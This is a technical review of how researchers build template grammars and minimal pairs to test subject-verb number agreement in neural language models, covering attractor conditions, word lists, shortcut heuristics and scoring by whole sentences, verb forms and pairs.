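# Template grammars for testing subject-verb number agreement in neural language models

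## What a number agreement test asks of a language model

In English, a present-tense verb takes one form after a singular subject and another after a plural one, as in "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark". Linguists call this rule subject-verb number agreement. A language model learns from text to assign probabilities to words in context. To test a model on agreement, a researcher gives it the beginning of a sentence, up to the verb, and compares the probabilities of the verb's singular and plural forms. The model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical form.

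*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) describes number agreement as perhaps the oldest probe of syntax in neural networks and traces it to a 1991 paper by Jeffrey Elman. Agreement is a good test of syntax because the rule has few exceptions and the right verb form depends on how words group into phrases, which plain text does not mark. Scores have risen a good deal since researchers began testing modern networks in 2016. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews recent experiments and concludes that large models now outperform people on agreement. Much current work therefore examines how models arrive at the right form and how far their success depends on particular words and sentence patterns.

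### How a model supplies the answer

Most language models process text from left to right and, after each word, assign every word in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, illustrate the training with the sentence "the children went outside to play". After the first five words, the training procedure adjusts the network to make the probability of "play" as large as possible. The network is trained this way on a large collection of text, and nobody labels the subjects or the verbs.

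Multiplying the next-word probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, as Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) set out in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the words in order, and the bar means "given". For the beginning "The keys to the cabinet", the tester needs only two of the model's outputs, the probabilities of "are" and "is". Both may be low, since "in", "that", "had" and many other words could come next, but the test depends only on which of the two is higher.

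A language model can give a verb a much higher probability when it agrees with its subject than when it doesn't. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, Titus von der Malsburg and Sebastian Padó (2026) ran eleven models on sentences such as "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly was designed". They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability. The verb averaged 5.5 bits when it agreed with its subject and 11.3 bits when it did not, or probabilities of roughly 1 in 45 and 1 in 2,500.

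A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, so that only one is grammatical. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) gives "The author laughs" and "The author laugh" as the simplest case. Because the words before the verb are identical, any difference in probability up to and including the verb comes from the verb form alone.

Masked models, which learn to restore hidden words from the text on both sides of the gap, need a different procedure. The best-known is BERT, released by Google in 2018. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) gave BERT complete sentences such as "the game that the guard hates is bad", replaced the verb under test ("is") with a placeholder, and compared the scores for "is" and "are". In a sentence like "The keys are gifts", the noun after the verb reveals the verb's number, so Goldberg dropped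 the natural sentences in which the verb was "is" or "are". He also dropped verbs with a form that BERT's vocabulary splits into pieces, such as "swims", because the model fills the gap with a single vocabulary entry.

### Why word order is not enough

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural although the noun next to it is singular. The subject is "the keys to the cabinet", which contains the smaller phrase "to the cabinet". Its head, the noun that determines its number, is "keys". Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, state the rule that the verb agrees with the highest noun phrase that immediately precedes it in the same clause, where "highest" refers to a tree diagram of the sentence. The number of words between the head and the verb doesn't matter. Lappin starts from "The students submit a final project" and adds words between "students" and "submit"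 that mention first the program in which the students are enrolled, then its department, then a colleague who teaches there. The verb stays plural although three singular nouns are now closer to it.

Under the hierarchical rule, a verb agrees with the head of its subject phrase, wherever the head stands. A linear heuristic is a shortcut that uses only word order or frequency. Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, contrast the two with "the dogs in the park bark/barks". The hierarchical rule gives "bark", while the heuristic of agreeing with the most recent noun gives "barks". They note that in most sentences people produce, the subject is also the most recent noun, so the heuristic gives the right answer.

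The two differ when the sentence contains an attractor, a noun other than the subject whose number differs from the subject's. In "the keys to the cabinet", the attractor is "cabinet". "The keys to the cabinets" has no attractor because both nouns are plural. Two nouns give four conditions, one for each combination of singular (S) and plural (P). The letters follow the order of the nouns, so SP is a singular subject followed by a plural noun. SS and PP are congruent conditions, and SP and PS are incongruent.

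| Condition | Sentence beginning | Hierarchical rule | Most recent noun | Always singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | The key to the cabinet | is | is | is |
| SP | The key to the cabinets | is | are | is |
| PS | The keys to the cabinet | are | is | is |
| PP | The keys to the cabinets | are | are | is |

On a test with equal numbers of each condition, a model that followed the most recent noun would score 50%, and so would a model that always chose the singular. Accuracy on each condition is needed to distinguish them. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) found both patterns in small models during training. The models first gave "is" a higher probability than "are" almost always. Later they followed the preceding noun, so accuracy rose when both nouns were plural (PP) and fell when a plural noun came after a singular subject (SP). Accuracy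 improved in all conditions only after that.

### From slips of the tongue to Wikipedia

The test comes from research on human speech. People sometimes say things like "The time for fun and games are over", and Bock and Miller wanted to know what causes such errors. They played recorded sentence beginnings to 40 students, who had to repeat each one quickly and then finish the sentence however they liked. The 32 experimental beginnings came in all four combinations of singular and plural nouns, and in a short and a long version ("The key to the cabinets", "The key to the ornate Victorian cabinets"). Each student heard one version of each beginning, mixed with 56 simple fillers.

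The 1,280 responses contained 63 agreement errors, and 57 of these followed incongruent beginnings. Of those 57, 50 came after a singular subject with a plural noun, and 7 came after a plural subject with a singular noun. Length had no reliable effect. Incongruent beginnings produced 28 errors in the short version and 29 in the long one, which does not fit well with an older idea that speakers forget the subject's number as more words follow it. Plural nouns also affect readers, who get past the wrong verb faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty". The eleven models of von der Malsburg and Padó showed a similar effect. After a singular subject, a plural attractor cut the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits, making it about five times as probable.

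Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, brought the question to modern neural networks, using sentences from Wikipedia instead of invented ones. They searched for sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off just before the verb, and recorded whether the verb was singular or plural. The original verb gave the correct answer, so they could build about 1.35 million problems without identifying any subjects. They kept 90% of the problems for testing to have enough examples of uncommon constructions. The network was an LSTM, a type that reads one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, and it had only 50 units. In the main experiment, they trained it directly to choose between "singular" and "plural".

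The network chose wrongly in 0.83% of cases. That figure means little on its own because most sentences in running text are easy. Even a control network given only the nouns of each sentence, in order, made errors in fewer than 5%. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, against 0.7% and 1.4% when that noun matched the subject. A rule of agreeing with the most recent noun would have failed in all of these attractor cases, so the network had learned something better. With four attractors it erred in only 17.6% of cases, while the error rate of the noun-only controls reached 84%. The network did worse on relative clauses that lack an opening "that", as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill", where a single attractor led to 25% errors.

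Linzen and colleagues also tested language models, which learn only to predict the next word. A small LSTM trained this way made errors in 6.78% of all cases, more than the noun-only controls, and did worse than chance on the hardest cases. A much larger model from Google, with about a billion parameters, made errors in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone is not enough for a network to learn agreement.

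Later work overturned this conclusion. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, trained LSTMs only on next-word prediction, searched more carefully for good training settings, and obtained high accuracy on long-distance agreement in four languages. They also repeated the relevant 2016 experiment, and their models outperformed the earlier ones. A year later Goldberg reported 96% to 97% accuracy for BERT on the 2016 sentences with one to four attractors. By then agreement had become a standard test of neural networks, as Baroni (2021) describes in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*.

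### Why researchers began to generate their sentences

Difficult cases are rare in natural text. In the 2016 dataset that Goldberg used, 24,031 sentences had one attractor, 946 had three and 254 had four. The shortage is worse for researchers who want reliable syntactic annotation. Gulordava and colleagues took their sentences from treebanks, collections of text with annotated sentence structure, and required at least three words between the two agreeing items. This left them with 41 English sentences of two types, so one wrong answer moves the score by more than two percentage points.

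An automatic parser, a program that works out sentence structure, can search far more text. Linzen and colleagues used one to find the attractors in their test sentences. But Marvin and Linzen point out that parsers are more likely to make errors on more complex constructions, which are the sentences the test needs most.

A model can sometimes choose the right verb form without using grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", an example from Gulordava and colleagues, it can arrive at "bark" just because that word occurs with "dogs" more often than with "neighbourhood". Some naturally occurring test sentences also have more than one right answer. Gulordava and colleagues found "if you have any questions or need/needs" among their own test sentences, where "need" fits as a verb and "needs" fits as a noun parallel to "questions".

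Generated sentences avoid much of this. The researcher writes a template, a fixed sequence of word classes such as "the NOUN near the NOUN VERB", and a lexicon, the lists of words that fill its slots, such as "farmer" and "parent" for the nouns and "smiles" and "smile" for the verb. A program then produces the combinations. The researcher knows in advance where the subject is, can give every condition the same number of sentences, and controls the choice of words. Linzen and colleagues had already done this on a small scale in 2016. To study the inner workings of their network, they built 80 sentence beginnings from two patterns, "The toy(s) of the boy(s)" and "The toy(s) that the boy(s)", instead of using Wikipedia sentences. Marvin and Linzen then used the method to build a test with about 350,000 sentence pairs. More recently, Studdiford and Misra generated 700 pairs for each number of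 attractors from zero to three, so that the rare cases count as much as the common ones.

Sentences generated from templates lack the variety of natural text. Marvin and Linzen concede that their examples are "somewhat artificial", but argue that a test of syntax should contain as few cues from meaning as possible. This is a good defence, but templates can also leave out difficulties that occur in natural text. When Linzen and colleagues read a sample of their network's mistakes, they found some that a template writer might well not think to include. One was the compound noun, as in "Conservation refugees live in a world colored in shades of gray", where the network predicted a singular verb. Another was the verb that looks like a plural noun: "drives" in "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed" seems to have acted as an attractor. Sentences from one template also share one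 structure, and a result for that structure may not hold for others. The models of von der Malsburg and Padó resembled human readers when the attractor was in a prepositional phrase, but not in sentences with relative clauses.

The choice of test sentences can affect a model's score. Goldberg found that the same BERT models that scored 96% to 97% on Wikipedia sentences with attractors scored 85% on Marvin and Linzen's generated sentences with a prepositional phrase, even though half of the generated sentences contain no attractor. Part of the drop may be because the generated sentences have fewer cues from meaning. The verbs also differ, because Goldberg kept "is" and "are" only in the generated set, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

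Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words in treebank sentences with random words of the same class, producing nonce sentences that are grammatical but meaningless. This preserves natural sentence structure while removing word associations that could help a model choose the verb's number, but the method can test only the hard cases that the treebank contains.

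## Writing the grammar: sentence patterns, word lists and conditions

To build a template test, a researcher chooses the sentence patterns, the words for each slot, the number conditions, and how many of the possible sentences to keep. Marvin and Linzen wrote a small grammar for each pattern and kept every sentence it could produce. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) fixed one sentence structure per task and drew a few hundred sentences at random for each condition. Later studies have reused the patterns and word lists from both papers, so these early choices still affect results.

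### Expanding every combination

Marvin and Linzen describe each pattern with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one symbol with words or further symbols. The rules for the simplest pattern are:

```
Simple agreement → D MS MV
D  → the
MS → author, pilot, ...
MV → laughs, smiles, ...
```

D is the determiner, MS the main subject and MV the main verb. A program replaces each symbol with a word from the right list to produce "the author laughs", "the author smiles", "the pilot laughs" and so on. It then swaps the verb form to make the ungrammatical sentence in each pair.

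These grammars are non-recursive, meaning that no symbol can reappear inside its own expansion. A rule that expanded a noun phrase into "the farmer near" plus another noun phrase would be recursive, because it could apply to its own output without limit, producing "the farmer near the farmer near the farmer" and so on. Without such rules, the grammar generates a finite number of sentences, and the program can list them all.

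A prepositional phrase adds three more slots. In similar notation, these rules produce the sentences with a singular subject and a plural second noun (condition SP):

```
Across a prepositional phrase, SP → D MS Prep D EP MV
D    → the
MS   → author, farmer, ...       (10 words)
Prep → near, behind, ...         (6 prepositions)
EP   → parents, chefs, ...       (10 words)
MV   → laughs, smiles, ...       (7 verbs)
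```

The rules yield 10 × 6 × 10 × 7 = 4,200 pairs, one of which is "The farmer near the parents smiles" and "The farmer near the parents smile". The other three conditions use the singular or plural forms of the same words, so the four together contain 16,800 pairs. Because every word occurs equally often in each condition, a difference in accuracy between SP and PS cannot come from one condition having easier nouns.

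The full lists for the agreement patterns are short:

| Slot | Words |
|---|---|
| Main subjects, people | author, consultant, customer, farmer, manager, officer, pilot, senator, surgeon, teacher |
| Main subjects, things | book, game, movie, novel, painting, picture, poem, show, song |
| Nouns inside a phrase or relative clause | architect, assistant, chef, dancer, executive, minister, parent, security guard, skater, taxi driver |
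| Main verbs for people | laugh, smile, swim, be old, be short, be tall, be young |
| Main verbs for things | be bad, be good, be new, be popular, be unpopular, bring joy to people, interest people |
| Verbs inside a relative clause | admire, hate, like, love |
| Prepositions after people | across from, behind, in front of, near, next to, to the side of |
| Prepositions after things | by, from |
| Long verb phrases | be twenty three years old, enjoy playing tennis with colleagues, know many different foreign languages, like to watch television shows, write in a journal every day |
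| Opening clause ("The bankers knew ...") | banker, mechanic; knew, said, thought |

Marvin and Linzen put nouns for people and nouns for things in separate lists to avoid sentences like "the apple laughs". The separate lists also let them vary how similar the two nouns in a sentence are. Experiments suggest that two nouns for people in one sentence confuse human readers more than one for a person and one for a thing.

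The sentences about things add 5,600 pairs to the prepositional pattern, for a total of 22,400. (This total requires ten nouns for things, but the published list has nine.) Marvin and Linzen put the size of their whole test at about 350,000 pairs, but the counts in their results add up to 337,072 sentences, or 168,536 pairs. Goldberg, who counted in pairs, gives 140 for the simple pattern, where Marvin and Linzen list 280 sentences. Of the 168,536 pairs, 126,260 test subject-verb agreement. The others test reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" and words such as "ever", which normally need a negative context.

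Full expansion also produces many near-copies. Four sentences, including "The author is tall" and "The author is old", differ only in the adjective. A model that reads from left to right chooses between "is" and "are" before it reaches the adjective, so at the verb these four sentences are one test. Repetition is worse when the tested verb is inside a relative clause, as with "love" in "The farmer that the parents love swims". The main verb comes later, so each test occurs seven times, once for each main verb, and 22,400 pairs contain only 3,200 different tests. Marvin and Linzen compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which also depend on the later words, so their copies did not all give identical results. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, removed the duplicates and then scored the same sentences at the verb.

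### Sampling from small pools

Lakretz and colleagues wrote seven structures that become harder in steps:

| Task | Example | Words between subject and verb | Noun between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | the boy greets the guy | 0 | none |
| Adv | the boy probably greets the guy | 1 | none |
| 2Adv | the boy most probably greets the guy | 2 | none |
| CoAdv | the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy | 3 | none |
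| NamePP | the boy near Pat greets the guy | 2 | a name |
| NounPP | the boy near the car greets the guy | 3 | singular or plural |
| NounPPAdv | the boy near the car kindly greets the guy | 4 | singular or plural |

Comparing CoAdv with NounPP separates the effect of distance from that of interference. Both put three words between "boy" and "greets", but only NounPP has a noun there that can differ in number from the subject. If a model does well on CoAdv and badly on NounPP, distance alone does not explain its NounPP errors.

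The words come from pools of 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs, 10 adverbs, 5 prepositions, 10 names and 10 nouns for places. Lakretz and colleagues picked words that make sense in any combination. The tasks without a second noun have two conditions (S and P), as does NamePP, because a name is always singular. The last two tasks have four each. Each of the 18 conditions has 600 sentences, for a total of 10,800.

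The NounPP task can also be written as a grammar:

```
Sentence[x,y] → the Noun[x] Prep the Place[y] Verb[x] the Object
Noun[x]   → boy(s), guy(s), ...     (20 nouns)
Prep      → near, ...               (5 prepositions)
Place[y]  → car(s), ...             (10 nouns)
Verb[x]   → greet(s), ...           (15 verbs)
Object    → a singular noun from the first list, other than the subject
```

Here x and y each stand for S or P. The agreement rule is the repeated x: the verb always takes the number of the first noun and never that of the place noun. For each choice of x and y, the grammar produces

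20 × 5 × 10 × 15 × 19 = 285,000 sentences,

with 19 possible objects because one noun is already the subject. The sample of 600 is one sentence in 475.

The figure of 285,000 overstates the variety, because only 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 different beginnings precede the verb. Combined with the 15 verbs, they give 15,000 different choices between a singular and a plural form. The object comes after the verb, so it cannot affect a score taken at the verb, though it can affect the score of a whole sentence or a score from a masked model such as BERT. A uniform random sample of 600 sentences contains about 450 different beginnings. A sample of 6,000 would contain nearly all 1,000, and a larger one would only pair them with more verbs. More variety requires longer word lists. The same limit applies to full expansion, since Marvin and Linzen's 4,200 pairs in the SP condition above come from 600 beginnings.

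In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) reused these templates and pools, added words and relative clauses, and sampled 300 sentence beginnings per structure. They generated their sentences to avoid word pairs that a model might remember from its training text.

A more recent grammar combines features of both designs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 subject nouns, 16 nouns for the phrase that follows, and the same six prepositions as Marvin and Linzen. Every sentence stops before the verb, so objects don't inflate the count. The model chooses between "is" and "are", "was" and "were", or "has" and "have". Yao and colleagues drew 400 pairs to look for the parts of the model that handle agreement and a separate 192 to check what they found.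 Unlike in Marvin and Linzen's grammar, a pair consists of two openings such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and the model must choose the right verb after both, so a model that always prefers the singular fails every pair.

### Which shortcuts a pattern can expose

The choice of conditions decides which wrong rules a test can detect. On the NounPP pattern, six simple rules would do as follows:

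| Rule for the verb | SS: boy, car | SP: boy, cars | PS: boys, car | PP: boys, cars | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the head of the subject | right | right | right | right | 100% |
| Agree with the first noun | right | right | right | right | 100% |
| Agree with the most recent noun | right | wrong | wrong | right | 50% |
| Always plural | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| Always singular | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
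| Plural if any noun is plural | right | wrong | right | right | 75% |

A model could plausibly learn the last rule. Marvin and Linzen point out that a sentence with several nouns often has a plural verb, as in "the author and the pilot smile". The rule is wrong every time in SP and right everywhere else, so its overall score of 75% could be mistaken for partial knowledge of grammar. People also make most of their agreement errors in SP, so it is the most important condition to include in a test.

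These percentages assume equal numbers of sentences in each condition. *Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) balances singular and plural subjects but gives any noun between subject and verb the opposite number from the subject, which removes SS and PP. On such a set, the rule of agreeing with the most recent noun scores 0%, and "plural if any noun is plural" drops to 50%. The test penalizes shortcuts more heavily, but without congruent sentences it cannot show whether a model's errors come from the attractor or from the construction itself.

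In the NounPP pattern the subject is always the first noun, so no choice of conditions can separate the first-noun rule from the true rule. The subject is also the first noun in all seven tasks of Lakretz and colleagues. They cite earlier suggestions that LSTMs succeed partly by carrying forward the number of the first noun. They set relative clauses aside for the time being because these contain a second agreement, and looked for evidence of syntax inside the network instead.

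Marvin and Linzen's set does contain patterns on which the first-noun rule fails. In "The bankers knew the officer smiles", the verb agrees with the second noun, "officer", so a model that followed the first noun would choose "smile". The rule of agreeing with the most recent noun still gives the right answer, because that noun is "officer". The table gives each shortcut's score on all their agreement patterns.

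| Pattern | Example | Verb tested | Pairs | First noun | Most recent noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author laughs | laughs | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| Clause after "knew", "said" or "thought" | The bankers knew the officer smiles | smiles | 1,680 | 50% | 100% |
| Two short verb phrases | The senator smiles and laughs | laughs | 840 | 100% | 100% |
| Two long verb phrases | The manager writes in a journal every day and likes ... | likes | 400 | 100% | 50% |
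| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | smiles | 22,400 | 100% | 50% |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile | smile | 11,200 | 100% | 50% |
| Across an object relative clause, with or without "that" | The farmer that the parents love swims | swims | 44,800 | 100% | 50% |
| Inside an object relative clause, with or without "that" | The farmer that the parents love swims | love | 44,800 | 50% | 100% |

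A model that always makes the verb agree with the first noun fails on some patterns, and one that always follows the most recent noun fails on others, but no single pattern makes both fail. Pooling the patterns hides these failures. Over all 126,260 pairs, the first model would score 82% and the second 69%. Both figures depend on how many words fit each slot, so an overall score on such a set means little.

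To rule out both shortcuts at once, the subject must be neither the first noun nor the last before the verb. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) uses nested dependencies, in which one subject-verb pair lies between another subject and its verb. The short version has the form "The keys that the man holds are ...", where the inner verb "holds" agrees with "man", the most recent noun. The long version, "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...", adds three words, so that "cabinet" is the most recent noun and "man" is the second of three.

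Three nouns give eight conditions, each with a three-letter label. The sentence above is PSS (keys, man, cabinet). The first-noun rule wrongly gives "hold" here, but the most-recent-noun rule correctly gives "holds", because "cabinet" is also singular. In PSP, "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", both rules wrongly give "hold", as do a majority vote of the three nouns and the rule "plural if any noun is plural". Over all eight conditions, the first-noun and most-recent-noun rules each score 50% on the inner verb, the majority vote scores 75%, and "plural if any noun is plural" scores 62.5%.

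A crude rule that always makes the verb agree with the second noun still gets the inner verb right every time. But it picks the wrong noun for the outer verb "are", whose subject is the first noun, "keys". No rule that always picks the noun in the same position, counted from either end, can be right about both verbs. Testing both verbs of the same sentence is therefore more useful than adding more sentences that test only one.

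Hobbs and McCoy reach a similar result without nesting. Their test sentences have a phrase before the subject and another after it, as in "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts". In their hardest conditions, the nouns in both phrases differ in number from the subject, so a model that always makes the verb agree with the first noun, or always with the most recent noun, scores 0%. A model that always uses the second noun scores 100%, because these sentences have no outer verb on which that strategy would fail.

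An earlier verb can also reveal the correct number. In "The officers that love the skater smile", "love" has the same subject as "smile" and is closer to it than "officers" is, so a model could copy the plural from "love" without finding "officers". Sentences with two verb phrases joined by "and" have the same problem, and Hao's analysis of an LSTM indicates that the network did use the earlier verb and the word "and" in those sentences. In object relative clauses, the earlier verb can instead favor the wrong number. In "The author that the ministers like laughs", "like" is plural, as is the attractor "ministers", but "laughs" must be singular. Yao and colleagues avoid both problems with past-tense verbs, as in "The guard that liked the doctor", because "liked" has the same form after singular and plural subjects.

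Fixed phrases may contain nouns whose number the grammar does not control. In Marvin and Linzen's long verb phrases, the last noun before the tested verb is plural in four cases out of five ("languages", "shows", "years", "colleagues") and singular in one ("day"). Singular subjects are therefore followed by an attractor in 80% of these sentences, and plural subjects in only 20%. A lower score on singular subjects in this pattern could come from these nouns rather than from a general preference for plurals.

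### Choosing the words

Word lists can make sentences plausible or meaningless. Marvin and Linzen took a middle course between natural text and the nonce sentences of Gulordava and colleagues. Their sentences make sense, but the words give little help in finding the subject. In "The farmer near the parents smiles", both farmers and parents can smile. The NounPP sentences of Lakretz and colleagues control for this less strictly. In "the boy near the car greets the guy", only the boy can greet anyone, so a model could use meaning to find the subject. Yao and colleagues fill both noun slots with human nouns, as Marvin and Linzen do in their sentences about people.

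Random words remove such help entirely. Lasri and colleagues kept Marvin and Linzen's patterns and filled them from large lists of words of the right class, producing 10,000 sentences per pattern, such as "The gift in the origins reflects" and "The window fails". A low score is then harder to interpret, since a model may be poor at agreement or may have difficulty with strange sentences. Comparing plausible and random words in the same pattern helps separate these explanations, and Lasri and colleagues tested both.

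Random filling also makes ambiguities worse. One pattern leaves out "that", as in "The boy knows the girls play". After "The boy knows", a reader may expect an ordinary object, such as "the mathematics lessons", and so look for a noun where the verb belongs. Lasri and colleagues suspected that this explained BERT's errors on the pattern, so they added a version with "that", which BERT handled well.

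Many English words, such as "smile", can be either a noun or a verb, and the ending "-s" makes the noun plural but the verb singular. The plural form of a verb is also its bare form, so it appears in "to smile", "I smile" and "you smile" too. Lakretz and colleagues studied nested dependencies in Italian partly because, they say, this skews English counts heavily towards the plural form. Marvin and Linzen suggest the opposite, that a model might prefer singular verbs because they are more frequent. Both can be right, because verbs such as "is" and "greets" behave differently. Marvin and Linzen's verb list for human subjects mixes three ordinary verbs with four phrases that begin with "is" or "are". A list with only one kind of verb can produce a preference for one number that would disappear with another list.

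Hao found a problem with the word "like", which can be a verb, preposition, noun or adjective. A model's probability for "like" is the sum over all these uses. Suppose that after "The manager that the skater" a model gives 2% to "likes", 0.5% to "like" as a verb and 2% to "like" in its other uses. The correct verb form is four times as probable as the wrong one, but the test records an error because 2.5% is more than 2%. When Hao removed the sentences with "like" or "likes", the LSTM's accuracy rose from 81% to 95% on long verb phrases and from 85% to 93% inside object relative clauses without "that". In the latter pattern, this one word from a list of four had accounted for more than half of the errors. Inside object relative clauses, the network often gave "like" a higher probability where "likes" was correct, but never gave "likes" a higher probability where "like" was correct.

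The verb's length in tokens also matters. Language models process text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, while rarer ones are built from several. If a vocabulary contains "swim" but splits "swims" into "swim" and "s", the next-token probability of "swim" covers both forms, and comparing them takes a further step. Goldberg excluded such verbs from the BERT test, which removed 23,368 of 152,300 pairs, about 15%. Yao and colleagues use only nouns and verbs that are one token long in both singular and plural. Since vocabularies differ, a word list that meets this condition for one model may not meet it for another, so a comparison between models needs words that meet it for all of them.

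Capitalisation can change a score. Marvin and Linzen's sentences are entirely in lower case, while the vocabulary of the LSTM that Hao tested treats "The" and "the" as different words. When Hao capitalised the first word, accuracy rose from 65% to 84% across a prepositional phrase and from 68% to 87% across a subject relative clause, but fell from 100% to 96% in sentences like "The bankers knew the officer smiles". Hao attributes this to "The" appearing almost only at the start of a sentence, which makes it a cue to which noun is likely to be the subject. The cue helps when the first noun is the subject of the tested verb, but in the one pattern where accuracy fell, the subject is a later noun. Lower-case test sentences differ from the text a model is trained on, which normally has capitals. Capitalised sentences may reward the shortcut of treating the first noun as the subject, so a test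 that uses them needs patterns in which that shortcut fails.

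## Scoring a model and reading the score by condition

A language model can score 50% or 0% on the same sentences, depending on how the researcher turns its probabilities into a score. An average over all the sentences can also hide which ones the model gets wrong.

### Whole sentences or verb forms

Marvin and Linzen compared whole sentences. If s⁺ is the grammatical sentence of a minimal pair and s⁻ the ungrammatical one, the model is right when

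P(s⁺) > P(s⁻)

A narrower rule compares only the two verb forms after the beginning they share. With c for the beginning, v⁺ for the correct form and v⁻ for the wrong one, the model is right when

p(v⁺ | c) > p(v⁻ | c)

The probability of c is the same in both sentences and cancels, so the two rules can disagree only because of the words after the verb. Calling those words r:

log P(s⁺) − log P(s⁻) = [log p(v⁺ | c) − log p(v⁻ | c)] + [log p(r | c v⁺) − log p(r | c v⁻)]

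Suppose that after "The farmer near the parents" a model gives "are" a probability of 4% and "is" 3%, and then gives "tall" 1% after "are" and 2% after "is". Comparing only the verbs would count this as an error, even though the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability, since 0.03 × 0.02 is larger than 0.04 × 0.01.

Marvin and Linzen needed to compare whole sentences because their set covers more than verbs. "Most students have ever lived here" is ungrammatical because of how "most" and "ever" combine, so there is no single word to compare. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), an agreement benchmark for 101 languages, uses whole sentences so that one rule works whether the subject comes before or after the verb. In English templates the subject comes first, and comparing only the verbs is usually better, since later words mostly add noise. Marvin and Linzen's sentences with "ever" show how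 other words can outweigh the contrast being tested. Their LSTM scored 40% on the simple ones. It seemed to favor the grammatical sentence once it reached "ever", but the other words had given the ungrammatical sentence too large a lead.

Both rules compare two versions of one sentence, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal argument for doing so. The probability of a sentence depends on its grammar and also on how likely anyone is to express its message. Suppose a writer expresses message m with probability P(m) and makes an error with a small probability ε, and that there are K possible errors. Then, approximately,

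P(s⁺) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(s⁻) ≈ P(m) × ε × (1 − ε) / K

Dividing the second line by the first cancels P(m), the probability of the message, and leaves ε/K, the penalty for the error. If the two sentences express different messages, P(m) no longer cancels. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than several. These sentences differ in only one word, but that word is the subject, so the message changes too. An agreement test should therefore keep the subject and change the verb. Because a sentence's probability also depends on its message, no fixed probability separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, as Hu and colleagues confirmed with 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

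### Verbs that take more than one token

When a model's vocabulary splits a verb into tokens t₁ and t₂, the probability of the verb is the product of two steps. In logarithms this becomes a sum:

log p(v | c) = log p(t₁ | c) + log p(t₂ | c t₁)

Von der Malsburg and Padó scored split verbs this way and got the same overall pattern when they left those verbs out. But the sum fails when "swims" is split into "swim" and "s", because "swims" can then never be more probable than "swim". The researcher instead has to check whether, after "swim", the model gives more probability to "s" or to a token that starts a new word or ends the sentence.

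Some researchers divide the summed log-probability by the number of tokens, because longer forms tend to have lower probabilities. This can overcorrect. Suppose a one-token plural has a probability of 1%, while the singular needs two tokens with probabilities of 0.1% and 90%. The plural is about 11 times as probable, with a log-probability of −6.6 bits compared with −10.1 bits for the singular. Averaging over two tokens raises the singular's score to −5.1 bits, above the plural's, because the second token is easy to predict after the first. Michaelov and Arnett found this effect in their models. After the early stages of training, the average always favored the two-token singular, whatever the subject.

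Averaging also changes results for whole sentences. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models on 300 subject-verb agreement pairs. Mean accuracy was 95.1% with summed log-probabilities and 88.6% with the sum divided by sentence length. Restricting the word list to verbs with one token in each form, as Yao and colleagues do, avoids the choice between summing and averaging.

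A tester may also want to know how much total probability the model gives to the verbs under test. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) checks the total probability of "is", "are", "was" and "were" before it analyzes agreement. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses Marvin and Linzen's templates and adds up probabilities over about 1,100 pairs of verb forms.

### Counting sentences and counting pairs

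The simplest score is the share of sentences for which the model prefers the right verb. The stricter pair criterion gives credit only if the model is right after both the singular and the plural subject. For "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", Yao and colleagues require

p(is | The key …) > p(are | The key …) and p(is | The keys …) < p(are | The keys …)

A model that always prefers the singular therefore scores 50% on single sentences and 0% on pairs. A model that guesses gets each sentence right half the time and both sentences right ½ × ½ = 25% of the time. The table gives both scores for strategies from the earlier sections, with equal numbers of SS, SP, PS and PP.

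| Strategy | Single sentences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the head of the subject | 100% | 100% |
| Plural if any noun is plural | 75% | 50% |
| Guess | 50% | 25% |
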